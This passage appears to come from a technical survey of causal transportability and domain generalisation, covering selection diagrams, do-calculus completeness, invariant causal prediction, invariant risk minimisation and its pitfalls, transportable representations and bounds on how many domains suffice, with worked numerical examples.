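A set of recorded variables Z is S-admissible if it blocks every path from S to Y once we remove the arrows into X and hold X fixed. Age is S-admissible in the trial, because the only remaining path is S → Z → Y. The response in New York is then an average over age groups:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)

S-admissibility lets us drop s* from the first factor. The second factor is the age distribution in New York, since the treatment doesn't change anyone's age. This gives the transport formula:

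P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial in Los Angeles, and the second from New York's records. Suppose the treatment succeeds for 30% of younger people (group 0) and 70% of older people (group 1). If Los Angeles has equal numbers of younger and older people, the success rate there is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50. If New York is 20% younger and 80% older, its rate would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62.

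The formula fails if Z is only a stand-in for age. Suppose the trial recorded language skills, which depend on age but affect neither the treatment nor the outcome. In each city, half the people are now younger and half are older. In Los Angeles, all older people and no younger people have good skills, so the treatment succeeds for 30% of people with poor skills and 70% of people with good skills. In New York, all older people and 60% of younger people have good skills. New York's shares of people with poor and good skills are therefore again 20% and 80%, and the formula again gives 0.62. But the correct answer is 0.50, because the two cities have the same age distribution. The treatment would succeed for only 55% of New Yorkers with good skills, since many of them are young.

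The error comes from the path S → skills ← age → Y in the diagram, on which skills are a collider. Holding skills fixed opens the path, so they are not S-admissible. The path stays blocked if we hold no recorded variable fixed. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the graph with age as Z can produce every distribution that the graph with skills as Z can, so we cannot determine which formula to use from data on treatment, outcome and Z.

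A recorded variable can also lie between the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug brings a blood marker back to normal, which helps patients recover, and the cities differ only in how readily the marker responds. A hidden factor may affect both who takes the drug and who recovers, but no hidden factor affects the marker. The weights must then come from people in the target who took the drug:

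P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x)

Patients given the drug might recover 80% of the time when their marker becomes normal and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the marker becomes normal in 90% of treated patients in the source and 60% in the target, the recovery rate is 75% in the source and 60% in the target.

### Effects that need no adjustment, and effects that cannot be moved

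An effect is directly transportable if it is the same in both domains, so no adjustment is needed. The simplest case is a diagram whose only S node points at X. The domains then differ in who receives the treatment, but setting the treatment removes that difference, even if a hidden factor affects both X and Y. This is why planting had the same result in the two parks where undergrowth followed the season with 10% and 40% errors. The parks differed only in the mechanism that determined undergrowth, which planting overrides.

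Direct transport is especially useful in domain generalisation, where no target data are available. Felekis and colleagues point out that without such data, we can't evaluate a transport formula that contains target quantities, even if the effect is transportable in principle. A directly transportable effect doesn't require target data.

If S points at Y, the source experiment may no longer apply. In the graph X → Y ← S, without confounding, we can still find the effect from the target's own records, since P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x). But this route closes if a hidden U affects both X and Y:

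X → Y ← S, with X ← U → Y

The source experiment then gives no information about the target's mechanism for Y, and confounding distorts the target's records. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) identify this as the smallest graph in which the effect cannot be transported, in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove it with two models. In both, U is a fair coin and X = U when nobody intervenes. The outcome rules are:

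- Model 1: in the source, Y = 1 when X and U differ. In the target, Y = 1 when they agree.
- Model 2: in the source, Y = 1 when X and U differ. In the target, Y is always 1.

Since X and U have the same value unless someone intervenes, both models produce only Y = 0 in the source records and only Y = 1 in the target records. Both models also give the same results for every experiment in the source, where do(X = 1) gives Y = 1 half of the time. But in the target, do(X = 1) gives Y = 1 half of the time in model 1 and always in model 2. So no method could determine the effect of do(X = 1) in the target from the available data, however much there was.

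An effect can fail to carry over even when the S node doesn't point at Y. In the blood-marker example, S points only at the marker. If a second hidden factor affects both the marker and recovery, the marker is no longer S-admissible, and Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the drug's effect cannot be transported.

### Completeness and its assumptions

For larger graphs, we need a systematic method such as Pearl's do-calculus. Its three rules let us drop an observation, exchange an action for an observation, or drop an action, each under a condition that we can check in the graph by d-separation. To transport an effect, we try to rewrite P(y | do(x), s*) so that no term contains both S and do. We can then estimate the terms without S from source experiments and those without do from target records.

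Bareinboim and Pearl proved that this approach is complete, meaning that if the rules can't produce a formula, none exists. They also supplied an algorithm, sID, that always either finds a formula or shows that none exists. It splits the effect into factors, one for each group of variables linked by hidden common causes, and tries to take each factor from source experiments or compute it from target records. If neither is possible for some factor, the diagram contains a structure called an s-hedge.

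An effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains no s-hedge for it or for any part of it. An s-hedge is a pair of nested groups of variables that both lead to Y. Hidden common causes link the variables within each group, and an S node points into each group. Only the larger group includes the variable being set. In the smallest example, the groups are {Y} and {X, Y}.

The result is complete only relative to the diagram. It allows each variable to modify every effect that the diagram permits. Pearl and Bareinboim note that further assumptions, such as additive effects, can make more results transportable. When an effect is still not transportable, Felekis and colleagues derive an interval for it. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) extends the theory to predictions based on a representation.

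The theorem also assumes a correct diagram, which requires knowing the graph that both domains share and where their mechanisms may differ. A person who leaves out an S node by mistake gets a formula that looks just as valid as a correct one. The definition also assumes that data are available for every intervention in the source, and that the distributions are known exactly, with no sampling or measurement error.

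The theory also requires named variables that refer to the same thing in both domains, as age does, but a coordinate of a learned feature vector may not meet this requirement. In the factory example, coordinate 1 represented the part's shape, a cause of its type, under one lighting and its texture, an effect of its type, under the other. The arrow between coordinate 1 and the label would therefore have to point in opposite directions in the two domains. Pearl and Bareinboim exclude such cases from their basic definition, so learned features must be semantically aligned, as Cheng and Li require, before anyone can draw a selection diagram for them.

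Joshi and colleagues also ask whether a model's response to an intervention carries over to another domain. A steering vector, for example, is a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to change its behaviour. A vector that makes the model more honest on some prompts may not do so on others. Joshi and colleagues write that interpretability research has largely not adopted the tools of transportability to examine whether such effects carry over.

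### When observed and interventional invariance coincide

For a learned feature with a stable meaning, let Z be the feature again, and let it be the variable that someone sets. Two conditions connect what we observe with the label response:

- (i) No confounding remains: P(y | do(z), D) = P(y | z, D) in every domain.
- (ii) No difference between domains reaches Y except through Z. In the diagram, no open path leads from S to Y after we remove the arrows into Z and hold Z fixed. The label response is then directly transportable.

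If both hold, then for any two domains i and j,

P(y | z, D = i) = P(y | do(z), D = i) = P(y | do(z), D = j) = P(y | z, D = j)

Predictor invariance and an invariant label response therefore hold together. Condition (i) makes the observed and interventional quantities equal within each domain, so one is invariant exactly when the other is. Condition (ii) makes the label response invariant, whether or not we can learn anything about it from observation.

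The table shows the four combinations, each for a pair of parks. The last two columns give the chance of a deer when the undergrowth is observed to be dense and when rangers make it dense. In the first pair, the undergrowth is unrelated to the season, and the parks differ only in how often it is dense. In the second pair, the deer follow the undergrowth with 10% errors in one park and 20% in the other. In the third pair, the undergrowth follows the season with 10% errors in one park and 40% in the other. The fourth pair is parks A and B.

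| (i) No confounding | (ii) No other difference reaches Y | Graph | Observed | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | S → Z → Y | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Yes | No | Z → Y ← S | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.80 |
| No | Yes | S → Z → Y, Z ← U → Y | 0.82 and 0.58 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| No | No | Z → Y ← S, Z ← U → Y | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.50 |

Neither invariance requires marginal matching. If the undergrowth in the first pair were dense 50% of the time in one park and 80% in the other, marginal and class-conditional matching would fail, but P(Y | Z) and the label response would still be the same. In the fourth pair, all three observational invariances hold only by coincidence.

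Condition (i) also fails when the label affects the feature (Y → Z), as disease affects a medical image. The label response is then just the disease rate. If two hospitals have equal disease rates but different scanners, their label responses are the same, but P(Y | Z) can differ.

The conditions may also hold within groups when they fail overall. In the third pair of parks, if researchers record the season and analyze each season separately, season no longer confounds the results. In both parks, the chance of a deer where undergrowth is dense is 90% in the wet season and 10% in the dry season. The seasons are equally long, so the average is 50%, the same as when rangers plant undergrowth.

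### An image classifier based on the causal effect

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, applied the theory to whole images. In their graph, a hidden concept U, such as the features that make a bird a waterbird, affects both the image X and its label Y. The image also affects the label, because an annotator looks at it. The domains differ only in how the images come about, for instance in which backgrounds accompany which birds:

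S → X → Y, with X ← U → Y

This is the third row of the table, with the image in place of the feature. The image is a collider, so P(Y | X) can change between domains. P(Y | do(X)) is directly transportable, and Mao and colleagues proposed to classify images by it. However, they also proved that images and labels alone do not determine this effect in their graph. They therefore added three assumptions:

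- An image consists of causal factors, such as a bird's shape, and spurious factors, such as patches of water. Only the spurious factors share hidden causes with the label.
- A learned representation R keeps all the information about the causal factors.
- Given R from one image and patches from another, a network predicts the label an annotator would choose for the causal factors of the first and the spurious factors of the second.

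Under these assumptions,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P̂(r | x) · Σ_x′ P̂(y | r, x′) · P(x′)

The hats mark estimates by neural networks. To classify an image x, the method draws a representation r, pairs it with patches from a randomly chosen training image x′, and predicts the label. It repeats this with 256 images for each of 10 draws of r and averages the predictions. Averaging over many backgrounds is meant to remove the influence of any particular one. The network that reads the patches is small, so that it captures colour and texture but not shape, which R is meant to capture.

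Mao and colleagues tested the method on digits with coloured backgrounds and on photographs of birds, with the usual pairings changed in the test data. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test data | ERM | Same network, single pass | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 8.3 | 38.8 | 51.4 |
| Birds | 52.0 | 71.6 | 77.9 |

The single pass achieved about 70% of the large gain over ERM on digits and 75% on birds, so most of the improvement came from the network and its training. Averaging added another 13 points on digits and 6 on birds. On digits with the original colour pairings, accuracy fell from 99.5% with ERM to 82.9%.

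Mao and colleagues also trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on sketches and artistic renditions. Their method beat ERM with all six pretrained networks, by 1 to 9 points on sketches and 0.4 to 7 on renditions. An existing method that suppresses the features a classifier relies on most did better than theirs on renditions with two of the six networks. These test sets had no separate validation data, so they reported the best accuracy reached on the test sets, which probably makes the figures too high.

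The theoretical argument also does not cover hospitals with different tumour rates, because its graph keeps the distribution of concepts fixed. The formula requires causal and spurious factors to occur in every combination. If the training images never show waterbirds on land, the network has to extrapolate to that combination. Similarly, the photographs from parks A and B did not show what happens with dense undergrowth in the dry season.

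An invariant effect can also predict poorly. In the hospital example from the start, the chance of tumour was 40% whatever colour the stain was set to. It would be the same in another hospital that differed only in its staining, but it doesn't help predict which patients have tumours. Mao and colleagues substitute the causal effect for P*(Y | X), which works well only if most of the useful information in the image acts through the annotator's view of it.

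### Choosing an adjustment set without a graph

The need for a known graph is the most obvious obstacle to using the theory, and recent work relaxes it. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, combine a trial in the source with observational records from the target. In their notation, X is again the treatment and Z a set of covariates recorded before it. They look for a set that satisfies versions of both conditions: within groups defined by Z, the treatment is unconfounded, and no difference between domains affects the outcome. They call this an s-admissible backdoor set. For such a set,

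P(Y | do(X), Z, source) = P(Y | X, Z, target)

The left side comes from the trial and the right side from the target's records, so the method can test the equality without a graph. It starts with even odds that each candidate set is valid. It then compares how well two models predict the trial's outcomes, one trained first on the target's records and one trained without them. If the first predicts sufficiently better, the set is probably valid.

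Testing every subset would take too long. Lelova and colleagues proved that if a valid set exists, one also exists within the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all others irrelevant for predicting the outcome. Their algorithm adds or removes one of these variables at a time. If the best set it finds is not probable enough, the algorithm returns no estimate.

In simulations with 5,000 target records and between 50 and 300 trial participants, the method identified the valid set well, and did better with more trial data. When only some sets of covariates were valid, it predicted outcomes better than methods that used every covariate. A harder test used data from a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers. The researchers altered the observational records so that no valid set existed. When the strongest alteration affected 29% of customers, the method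 rejected the full set of covariates in all 20 runs, even with only 50 customers in the experimental data. When it affected 15%, the method rejected the set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 customers and 10 of 20 with 1,000. A competing test with a strict tolerance rejected it in 9 runs with 50 customers and all 20 with 1,000.

Instead of knowledge of the graph, the method requires experimental data from the source, which matching methods do not have, and that errors do not cancel. If confounding in the target shifts the records by exactly as much as the response differs between domains, the equality holds for an invalid set. Lelova and colleagues assume that this coincidence does not occur.

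Parks A and B are an example of such an accident. A planting experiment in park A would give the same deer rates as the records from park B, so the result would pass the test for carrying over to park B, even though planting has no effect there.

Matching makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose a training method has selected a feature because P(Y | Z) is the same in two domains, and the feature is unconfounded in the first. The experiment in the first domain then automatically agrees with the records from the second, even if the feature has a different effect in the second domain. Passing the test therefore adds no evidence about confounding in the second domain for a feature chosen this way.

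## When is invariance across the training domains enough for prediction?

To predict in a new domain, we need the relation between the features Z and the label Y to be the same there as in training, but we don't need to know what would happen if someone set a feature. If P(Y | Z), or its mean, is equal across the training domains, we have some evidence that it will be the same elsewhere, but not proof, because a new domain can differ from the training domains in ways that they don't differ from one another. Whether we can justifiably extend the invariance to a new domain depends on what we assume about the mechanisms.

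### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the equation that produces the label:

Y = f(direct causes of Y, noise)

If the noise is independent of the direct causes, P(Y | direct causes) depends only on f and the noise distribution, so it stays the same when other parts of the system change. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models under interventions on any variables except Y. These interventions may fix a variable at a value, shift or rescale its noise, or change its equation. The result can fail if an intervention acts on Y, if a hidden variable affects both Y and its causes, or if we leave out a direct cause.

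Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property to look for the causes:

1. Test for every subset of the recorded variables whether its relation to Y is the same in all domains.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the variables that appear in all of them.

With a test at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that the result contains only direct causes. This is because the true set of causes passes the test at least that often, and when it does, no other variable can be in every subset that passes.

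In the earlier example of two parks, deer follow the season with 10% errors, and undergrowth follows it more closely in the first park than in the second. Undergrowth alone fails the test because it predicts deer better in the first park. The season passes, alone or together with undergrowth. But the empty set also passes, since deer appear in half of the photographs in both parks, so the method returns nothing. In a third park, where the wet season lasts 80% of the year, deer appear in 74% of photographs. When data from that park are added, the empty set fails and the method returns the season.

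In linear models with Gaussian noise, observational data plus a separate intervention on each variable other than the label Y are enough to find all the direct causes of Y, as long as each intervention moves its variable away from the usual mean. For some causal graphs, a single well-placed intervention is enough. Both results require recorded variables that could be causes of Y, and single pixels are unlikely to be.

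### Invariant risk minimisation

In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea to learned features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an encoder h on which one head g is the best possible in every training domain. With Lₖ for the average loss in domain k, the objective is

minimise Σₖ Lₖ(g ∘ h), where g minimises Lₖ(g′ ∘ h) over all heads g′, for every k

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, with squared or logistic loss, the IRM constraint is the same as requiring E[Y | Z = z] to be equal in all training domains where z occurs. IRM therefore enforces predictor invariance of the mean, but the distribution of Z may differ between domains.

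The constraint is hard to optimise, so the practical version uses a linear head and a penalty. It minimises

Σₖ [ Lₖ(f) + λ · (slope of Lₖ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

where f is the prediction. The slope is zero if multiplying all predictions by a common factor would not reduce the loss in domain k.

This condition is weaker than predictor invariance. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, the label and two inputs are each 1 or −1. The input x₁ differs from the label 10% of the time in every domain. The input x₂ differs from it 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The best invariant prediction is 0.8x₁, the mean of Y given x₁. These are the losses, measured as half the mean squared error:

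| Domain | ERM | 0.8x₁ | IRM with a linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRM with a linear head relies on x₂ more than ERM does. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it predicts 0.29, but the mean of Y for such inputs is 0.38 and 0.50 in the training domains and 0.98 in the test domain. It meets the condition because a linear head gives only one equation per domain, so errors on some inputs can offset errors on others. More domains of this kind would not rule it out, because any predictor that meets the condition in two of them meets it for every error rate of x₂. This harms only its confidence, because all three predictors have the same sign as x₁ and so are right 90% of the time. In the problem that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, where x₁ is the weaker signal in training, IRM with a linear head does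 find the invariant predictor.

With too few domains, even the exact constraint can select the wrong features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model with two groups of Gaussian features. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, while the means and variances of the other d features depend on the domain. Suppose the input is a linear mixture of all the features and the encoder is linear. Then, apart from degenerate cases, the best IRM solution uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more than d training domains. With d or fewer, some combination of the changing features also has a single head that is optimal in every training domain, and using that combination lowers the training loss.

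For example, suppose two changing features have variance 1, and Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In one training domain the features have means Y and 0, and in the other 0 and Y. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum has mean Y and variance 2 in both domains, so P(Y = 1 | sum = s) = σ(s) in both. The sign of the sum predicts Y correctly 76% of the time in the training domains, but only 24% of the time in a new domain where the means are −Y and 0. A third training domain in which both features have mean Y would show that the sum is not invariant, since its mean there is 2Y.

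Dependence on changing features can be harder to detect in a nonlinear encoder. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that outputs only the invariant features when an input lies near the centre of a training domain, and all features otherwise. With 100 changing features and variance 1, the regions around the centres can be large enough that fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside them, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. In a domain whose centre is far away, nearly all inputs fall outside these regions, and the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%. The theorem shows that such an encoder exists and scores well in training, but not that an optimiser would find it.

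Predictor invariance also doesn't determine how informative a feature will be in a new domain. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the mean of the label Y is 0.3x₁ given x₁ alone and 0.3x₂ given x₂ alone. The distribution of x₁ is fixed, but the share of zeros in x₂ varies. If x₂ is rarely zero in training, IRM selects it over x₁, but x₂ gives almost no information about the label in a new domain where it is nearly always zero. Requiring the joint distribution of feature and label to match across domains would select x₁ here, but no feature can meet that requirement when label frequencies differ.

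An invariance found in training is more likely to extend to new domains if the domains vary in a regular way. Kamath and colleagues describe each domain by a parameter, such as the error rate of x₂. If the probabilities are only continuous in this parameter, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the training range. If the probabilities are analytic, their values on a short interval determine the rest. With finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two training domains then have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. This result does not cover the Gaussian features of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which take infinitely many values.

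### Transportable representations

The theory of transportability replaces such regularity with assumptions about which mechanisms the domains share. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024) apply it to representations. They call Z = h(X) transportable if the training distributions and the selection diagrams together determine E*[Y | Z = z] for every z, where the asterisk again marks the target domain. This means that all systems of domains that fit the diagrams and reproduce the training distributions give the same value of E*[Y | Z = z].

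Their main example is covariate shift, in which P(Y | X) is the same in every domain but the distribution of X changes. The inputs are binary, and the probability that Y = 1 is σ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …). With two inputs and the weights 2 and −2, the probabilities are:

| x₁ | x₂ | P(Y = 1) | Sum x₁ + x₂ | Projection 0.7x₁ − 1.3x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.7 |
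| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | −0.6 |

The sum is not transportable, because a sum of 1 can come from either of the two middle rows, and a new domain may mix them in any proportion. Among cases with a sum of 1, the probability of label 1 is 0.80 if 90% have x₁ = 1, but 0.20 if 10% do.

The projection is transportable because each of its values corresponds to one input, for which the training data give P(Y | X). Weights drawn at random from a normal distribution give every input a different value with probability one, for any number of binary inputs. The projection therefore keeps all the information in the input and transfers exactly as well as the raw input. This is little practical help for images, because almost no image occurs twice.

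Most encoders discard some information, so Jalaldoust and Bareinboim sort the inputs into three groups. An input is determined if Z always fixes its value, constrained if Z can rule out some values without always fixing one, and free if Z doesn't restrict it. For Z = (x₁, x₂ + x₃) and a fourth input x₄, x₁ is determined, x₂ and x₃ are constrained, and x₄ is free.

The augmented diagram adds a node C for the constraint, here C = x₂ + x₃, with arrows from x₂ and x₃. The rule that computes C is the same in every domain. Knowing Z is now equivalent to knowing x₁ and C, so

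E*[Y | Z = z] = P*(Y = 1 | x₁, C = c)

The right side involves only variables in the diagram. By Theorem 1, the representation is transportable if gTR, an existing algorithm for several source domains, can express this probability in terms of the training distributions.

The resulting formula may combine domains whose own predictions differ. Suppose tumours affect a feature, as in Y → Z, and a new hospital has the same tumour rate as hospital A and the same scanner as hospital B. Then

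P*(y | z) is proportional to P_A(y) · P_B(z | y)

In hospital A, 10% of patches contain tumour, and the feature is present in 60% of tumour patches and 30% of healthy ones. In hospital B, 50% of patches contain tumour, and the feature is present in 80% of tumour patches and 20% of healthy ones. The new hospital has A's tumour prevalence and B's feature rates. When the feature is present, the probability of tumour is 0.18 in A, 0.80 in B and 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31 in the new hospital. The representation is transportable because this last probability can be calculated from the data in A and B, even though predictor invariance fails.

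Jalaldoust and Bareinboim simulated a larger case of this kind with four inputs and two training domains. ERM did only slightly better than guessing. A classifier that used the one invariant input, a direct cause of the label, did better. The transport formula, which also used inputs that were not causes, did best once there was enough data.

### Transport without a diagram

When the diagram is unknown, predictor invariance can be used instead. Theorem 2 covers binary labels and representations Z whose values all occur in every training domain. Under two assumptions, the training data determine the target expectation E*[Y | Z] if and only if, for every z, E[Y | Z = z] is the same in all training domains. The target expectation then equals this shared value.

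The first assumption, causal mechanistic stability, is that all domains share one causal graph and that any mechanism that is the same across the training domains is also the same in the target. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim illustrate it with photographs of cats and dogs taken in one room in spring and summer, with autumn as the target. If people followed the same rule for switching on the lamp in spring and summer, the assumption implies that they also follow it in autumn. The lamp may still be on more often in autumn because the days are darker.

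Invariance is necessary under this assumption because the target could be identical to any of the training domains. If E[Y | Z] differs between two of them, the target could have either value. The assumption also rules out the calculation for the new hospital, because hospitals A and B differ in both tumour rate and scanner, and without a diagram either of these could change again.

Causal mechanistic stability fails when a new domain changes something that was constant in training. In the factory example, suppose the encoder outputs the texture T. Under both training lightings, P(Y = 1 | T = t) = σ(2t). At the new plant, where the duller finish lowers T by 2, this probability becomes σ(2(t + 2)). A part with T = 0 then has a 0.98 probability of being type 1, instead of 0.50.

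The other assumption, r-faithfulness, excludes coincidences. If E[Y | Z] is equal in two training domains, there must be a reason in the graph: holding the determined inputs and the constraint fixed must block every path from S to Y in the augmented diagram. Together, the assumptions make invariance sufficient:

1. Suppose E[Y | Z] is the same in all training domains but different in the target.
2. Some open path must then lead from S to Y, starting at a variable whose mechanism differs in the target.
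3. By causal mechanistic stability, that mechanism also differs between two training domains, so the same path is open between them.
4. By r-faithfulness, E[Y | Z] differs between those two domains, which contradicts step 1.

The covariate-shift example breaks r-faithfulness, although the paper does not mention this. In both training domains, all inputs with the same number of ones are equally likely. When the input has two components, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore equally common, and the probability of label 1 given a sum of 1 is 0.50 in both domains. The sum satisfies predictor invariance, but in a new domain that probability could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88.

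The sum of two Gaussian features in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues is a similar coincidence. Such a combination is not rare in their model, because one exists whenever there are at most d training domains and their means are linearly independent.

For continuous features and unrestricted encoders, coincidences exist for any finite number of domains. A theorem by Lyapunov implies that for any finite collection of continuous distributions, some region contains exactly half of each. Apply this to the distributions of the changing features for each label in each training domain, and let Z record only whether an input's changing features fall in the region. If the label frequencies are equal across domains, E[Y | Z] is the same in every training domain, although nothing in the graph implies this. If the densities are also linearly independent, we can adjust the region so that it contains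 slightly more than half of one label's distribution and slightly less than half of the other's in every domain, which makes Z informative. So r-faithfulness can't hold for all representations in this setting. The proof of Theorem 2 needs it only for the representation in use, but a method that searches for invariance may well select a representation that is invariant by coincidence.

Theorem 2 is about predictor invariance, for which matched feature distributions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example in which a number U is spread evenly over 1 to 100. With values chosen for convenience, suppose x₁ = 2U and x₂ = U in training, and the target adds 60 to both. The label is 1 when x₁, plus a little noise, reaches 100. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals U in both domains, so its marginal distribution matches even in the target. But its best threshold is 50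 in training and 20 in the target, so a head trained on it misclassifies about 30% of target inputs. The distribution of x₁ shifts by 60, but its best threshold is 100 in both domains.

The theorem is also about prediction rather than the effects of interventions. If every park is like park B, dense undergrowth predicts deer equally well in a new park, even though planting it has no effect on the deer.

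A training method that relies on the theorem must make E[Y | Z] equal across domains. IRM with a loss that only counts errors does not ensure this, because its constraint only requires P(Y = 1 | Z) to be on the same side of one half in every domain. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose imposing the constraint for every relative weighting of false positives and false negatives, which is equivalent to predictor invariance. The result by Kamath and colleagues implies that IRM with squared or logistic loss already ensures this invariance if the head is unrestricted.

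Equalising error rates across domains is a different requirement. In another example by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, label 1 has a probability of 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.6 when X = 0, so always predicting 1 is optimal in every domain. This classifier's error rate is 13% in a domain where X = 1 in 90% of cases and 37% in a domain where X = 1 in 10% of cases. A method that requires equal error rates would therefore reject an optimal classifier.

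### When the label causes the features

In many classification problems, the label causes the features, as when a disease affects a scan. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that the label then has no causal parents among the features, so the advice to predict from causal parents is useless. Invariant causal prediction would correctly select no features. Jiang and Veitch use the causal structure that the domains share to separate invariant features from unstable ones. They aim for a representation that has an invariant predictor and adapts quickly to new domains.

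In the graph Y → Z, where the feature Z is an effect of the label Y, Z satisfies predictor invariance under r-faithfulness only if the label frequency and the mechanism that produces Z are both constant across domains. If the label frequency differs, the graph has an edge S → Y, which no feature can block. If the mechanism differs, the graph has an edge S → Z, and conditioning on Z opens the path S → Z ← Y.

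In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the invariant features meet both conditions, because the label is generated first and its frequency is the same in every domain. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe a related result by Yoav Wald and colleagues about calibrated scores. A score is calibrated if it equals the fraction of inputs with that score that have label 1. For example, 70% of the inputs with a score of 0.7 have label 1. The result applies to a model where the label causes both stable and unstable Gaussian features. If there are d unstable features and at least 2d sufficiently varied training domains, a logistic score that is calibrated in every domain gives the unstable features no weight.

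### How many domains are enough?

These counts depend on detailed models of the features. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) avoids such models and does not require any invariance. It assumes that the training domains and the new domains are random draws from one population, and that some classifier in the class under consideration has a low error rate, say below 25%, in every domain. The aim is to find a classifier whose error rate is at most a threshold τ, say 30%, in nearly all new domains.

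Empirical risk minimization (ERM) can choose a classifier that does badly in some training domains. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 30% in every domain, and another has 0% in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM chooses the second because its average error rate is lower, at 25%. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate over the training domains, which here is the first.

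The number of domains this requires depends on the domain shattering dimension, m, which is the size of the largest set of domains that the classifiers can split in every possible way. This means that for each division of the set into two groups, some classifier has an error rate below τ − α in every domain of one group and above τ in every domain of the other, where α is a margin. The dimension is small if a classifier that does well in some domains usually does well in the others. It is 1 if each classifier's error rate is similar enough across all domains.

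With n training domains, enough labelled data from each, and a best classifier that is below the threshold by slightly more than α, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of new domains with error above τ ≤ C · [m (log n)² + log(1/δ)] / n

C is an unspecified constant. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, although this lower bound is for a slightly larger family of domains and a slightly stricter threshold. The dimension m is at most proportional to v · log(1/α), where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. A class learnable from one domain is therefore also learnable in this sense, although v can be very large for neural networks.

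Suppose C = 1, m = 1 and δ = 0.05, with natural logarithms. For five hospitals, the bound is 1.12, which rules nothing out because a share cannot exceed 1. For the 323 cameras in the wildlife dataset of Koh and colleagues, the bound is 0.11, so the classifier would meet the threshold for at least 89% of new cameras from the same population. The guarantee does not identify which cameras those are, and it does not apply to kinds of camera absent from that population.

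## What can be said when a prediction or effect does not carry over?

A feature whose relation to the label changes between domains can still be the best one to use. Jalaldoust and colleagues show this with a small system of binary variables. The label Y is 1 when an odd number of its ten recorded causes are 1, except that a hidden factor U flips it in 20% of cases. The data also include two other variables:

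- W is a copy of U with errors. Its error rate is 1% in one source domain, 2% in the other and 50% in the target.
- Z is an effect of the label. In every domain it equals Y in 90% of cases and W in the rest.

The causes also occur with different frequencies in each domain. These are the error rates of three classifiers:

| Classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
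| Only the causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The published figures look like sample estimates, since the equations give 1%, 2% and 50% for the classifier that uses W, and about 5% in each domain for the one that uses Z.

The causes are safe to predict from because the mechanism that produces the label is the same in every domain. But they contain no information about U, so a classifier that uses only the causes is wrong whenever U flips the label. W reveals the flips in the source domains but not in the target. Z reflects the label after any flip, and its mechanism doesn't change between domains.

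Z does not quite satisfy predictor invariance. By the equations, the chance of label 1 when Z = 0 is 6% in one source and 7% in the other. When Z = 1, it is 98% in both sources but 95% in the target. A method that required exact invariance would reject Z and predict from the causes instead, with about four times the error rate.

### Bounding the error in a new domain

Without target data, we can't know that Z's error rate there will be about 5%, but the diagram limits how high it can be. Z is wrong only when it copies W and W differs from the label, which happens in at most 10% of cases however W and the causes change in the target. The classifier that uses only the causes still has an error rate of 20%. The classifier that uses W could be wrong almost always, because W could become almost the exact opposite of U.

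Jalaldoust and colleagues call this kind of calculation partial transportability. Given the source distributions and a selection diagram, the task is to find a classifier's highest error rate across all target domains compatible with both. If the error rate is transportable, it is the same in every compatible target. Otherwise it can vary within a range, and more data from the same sources can narrow that range only up to a point.

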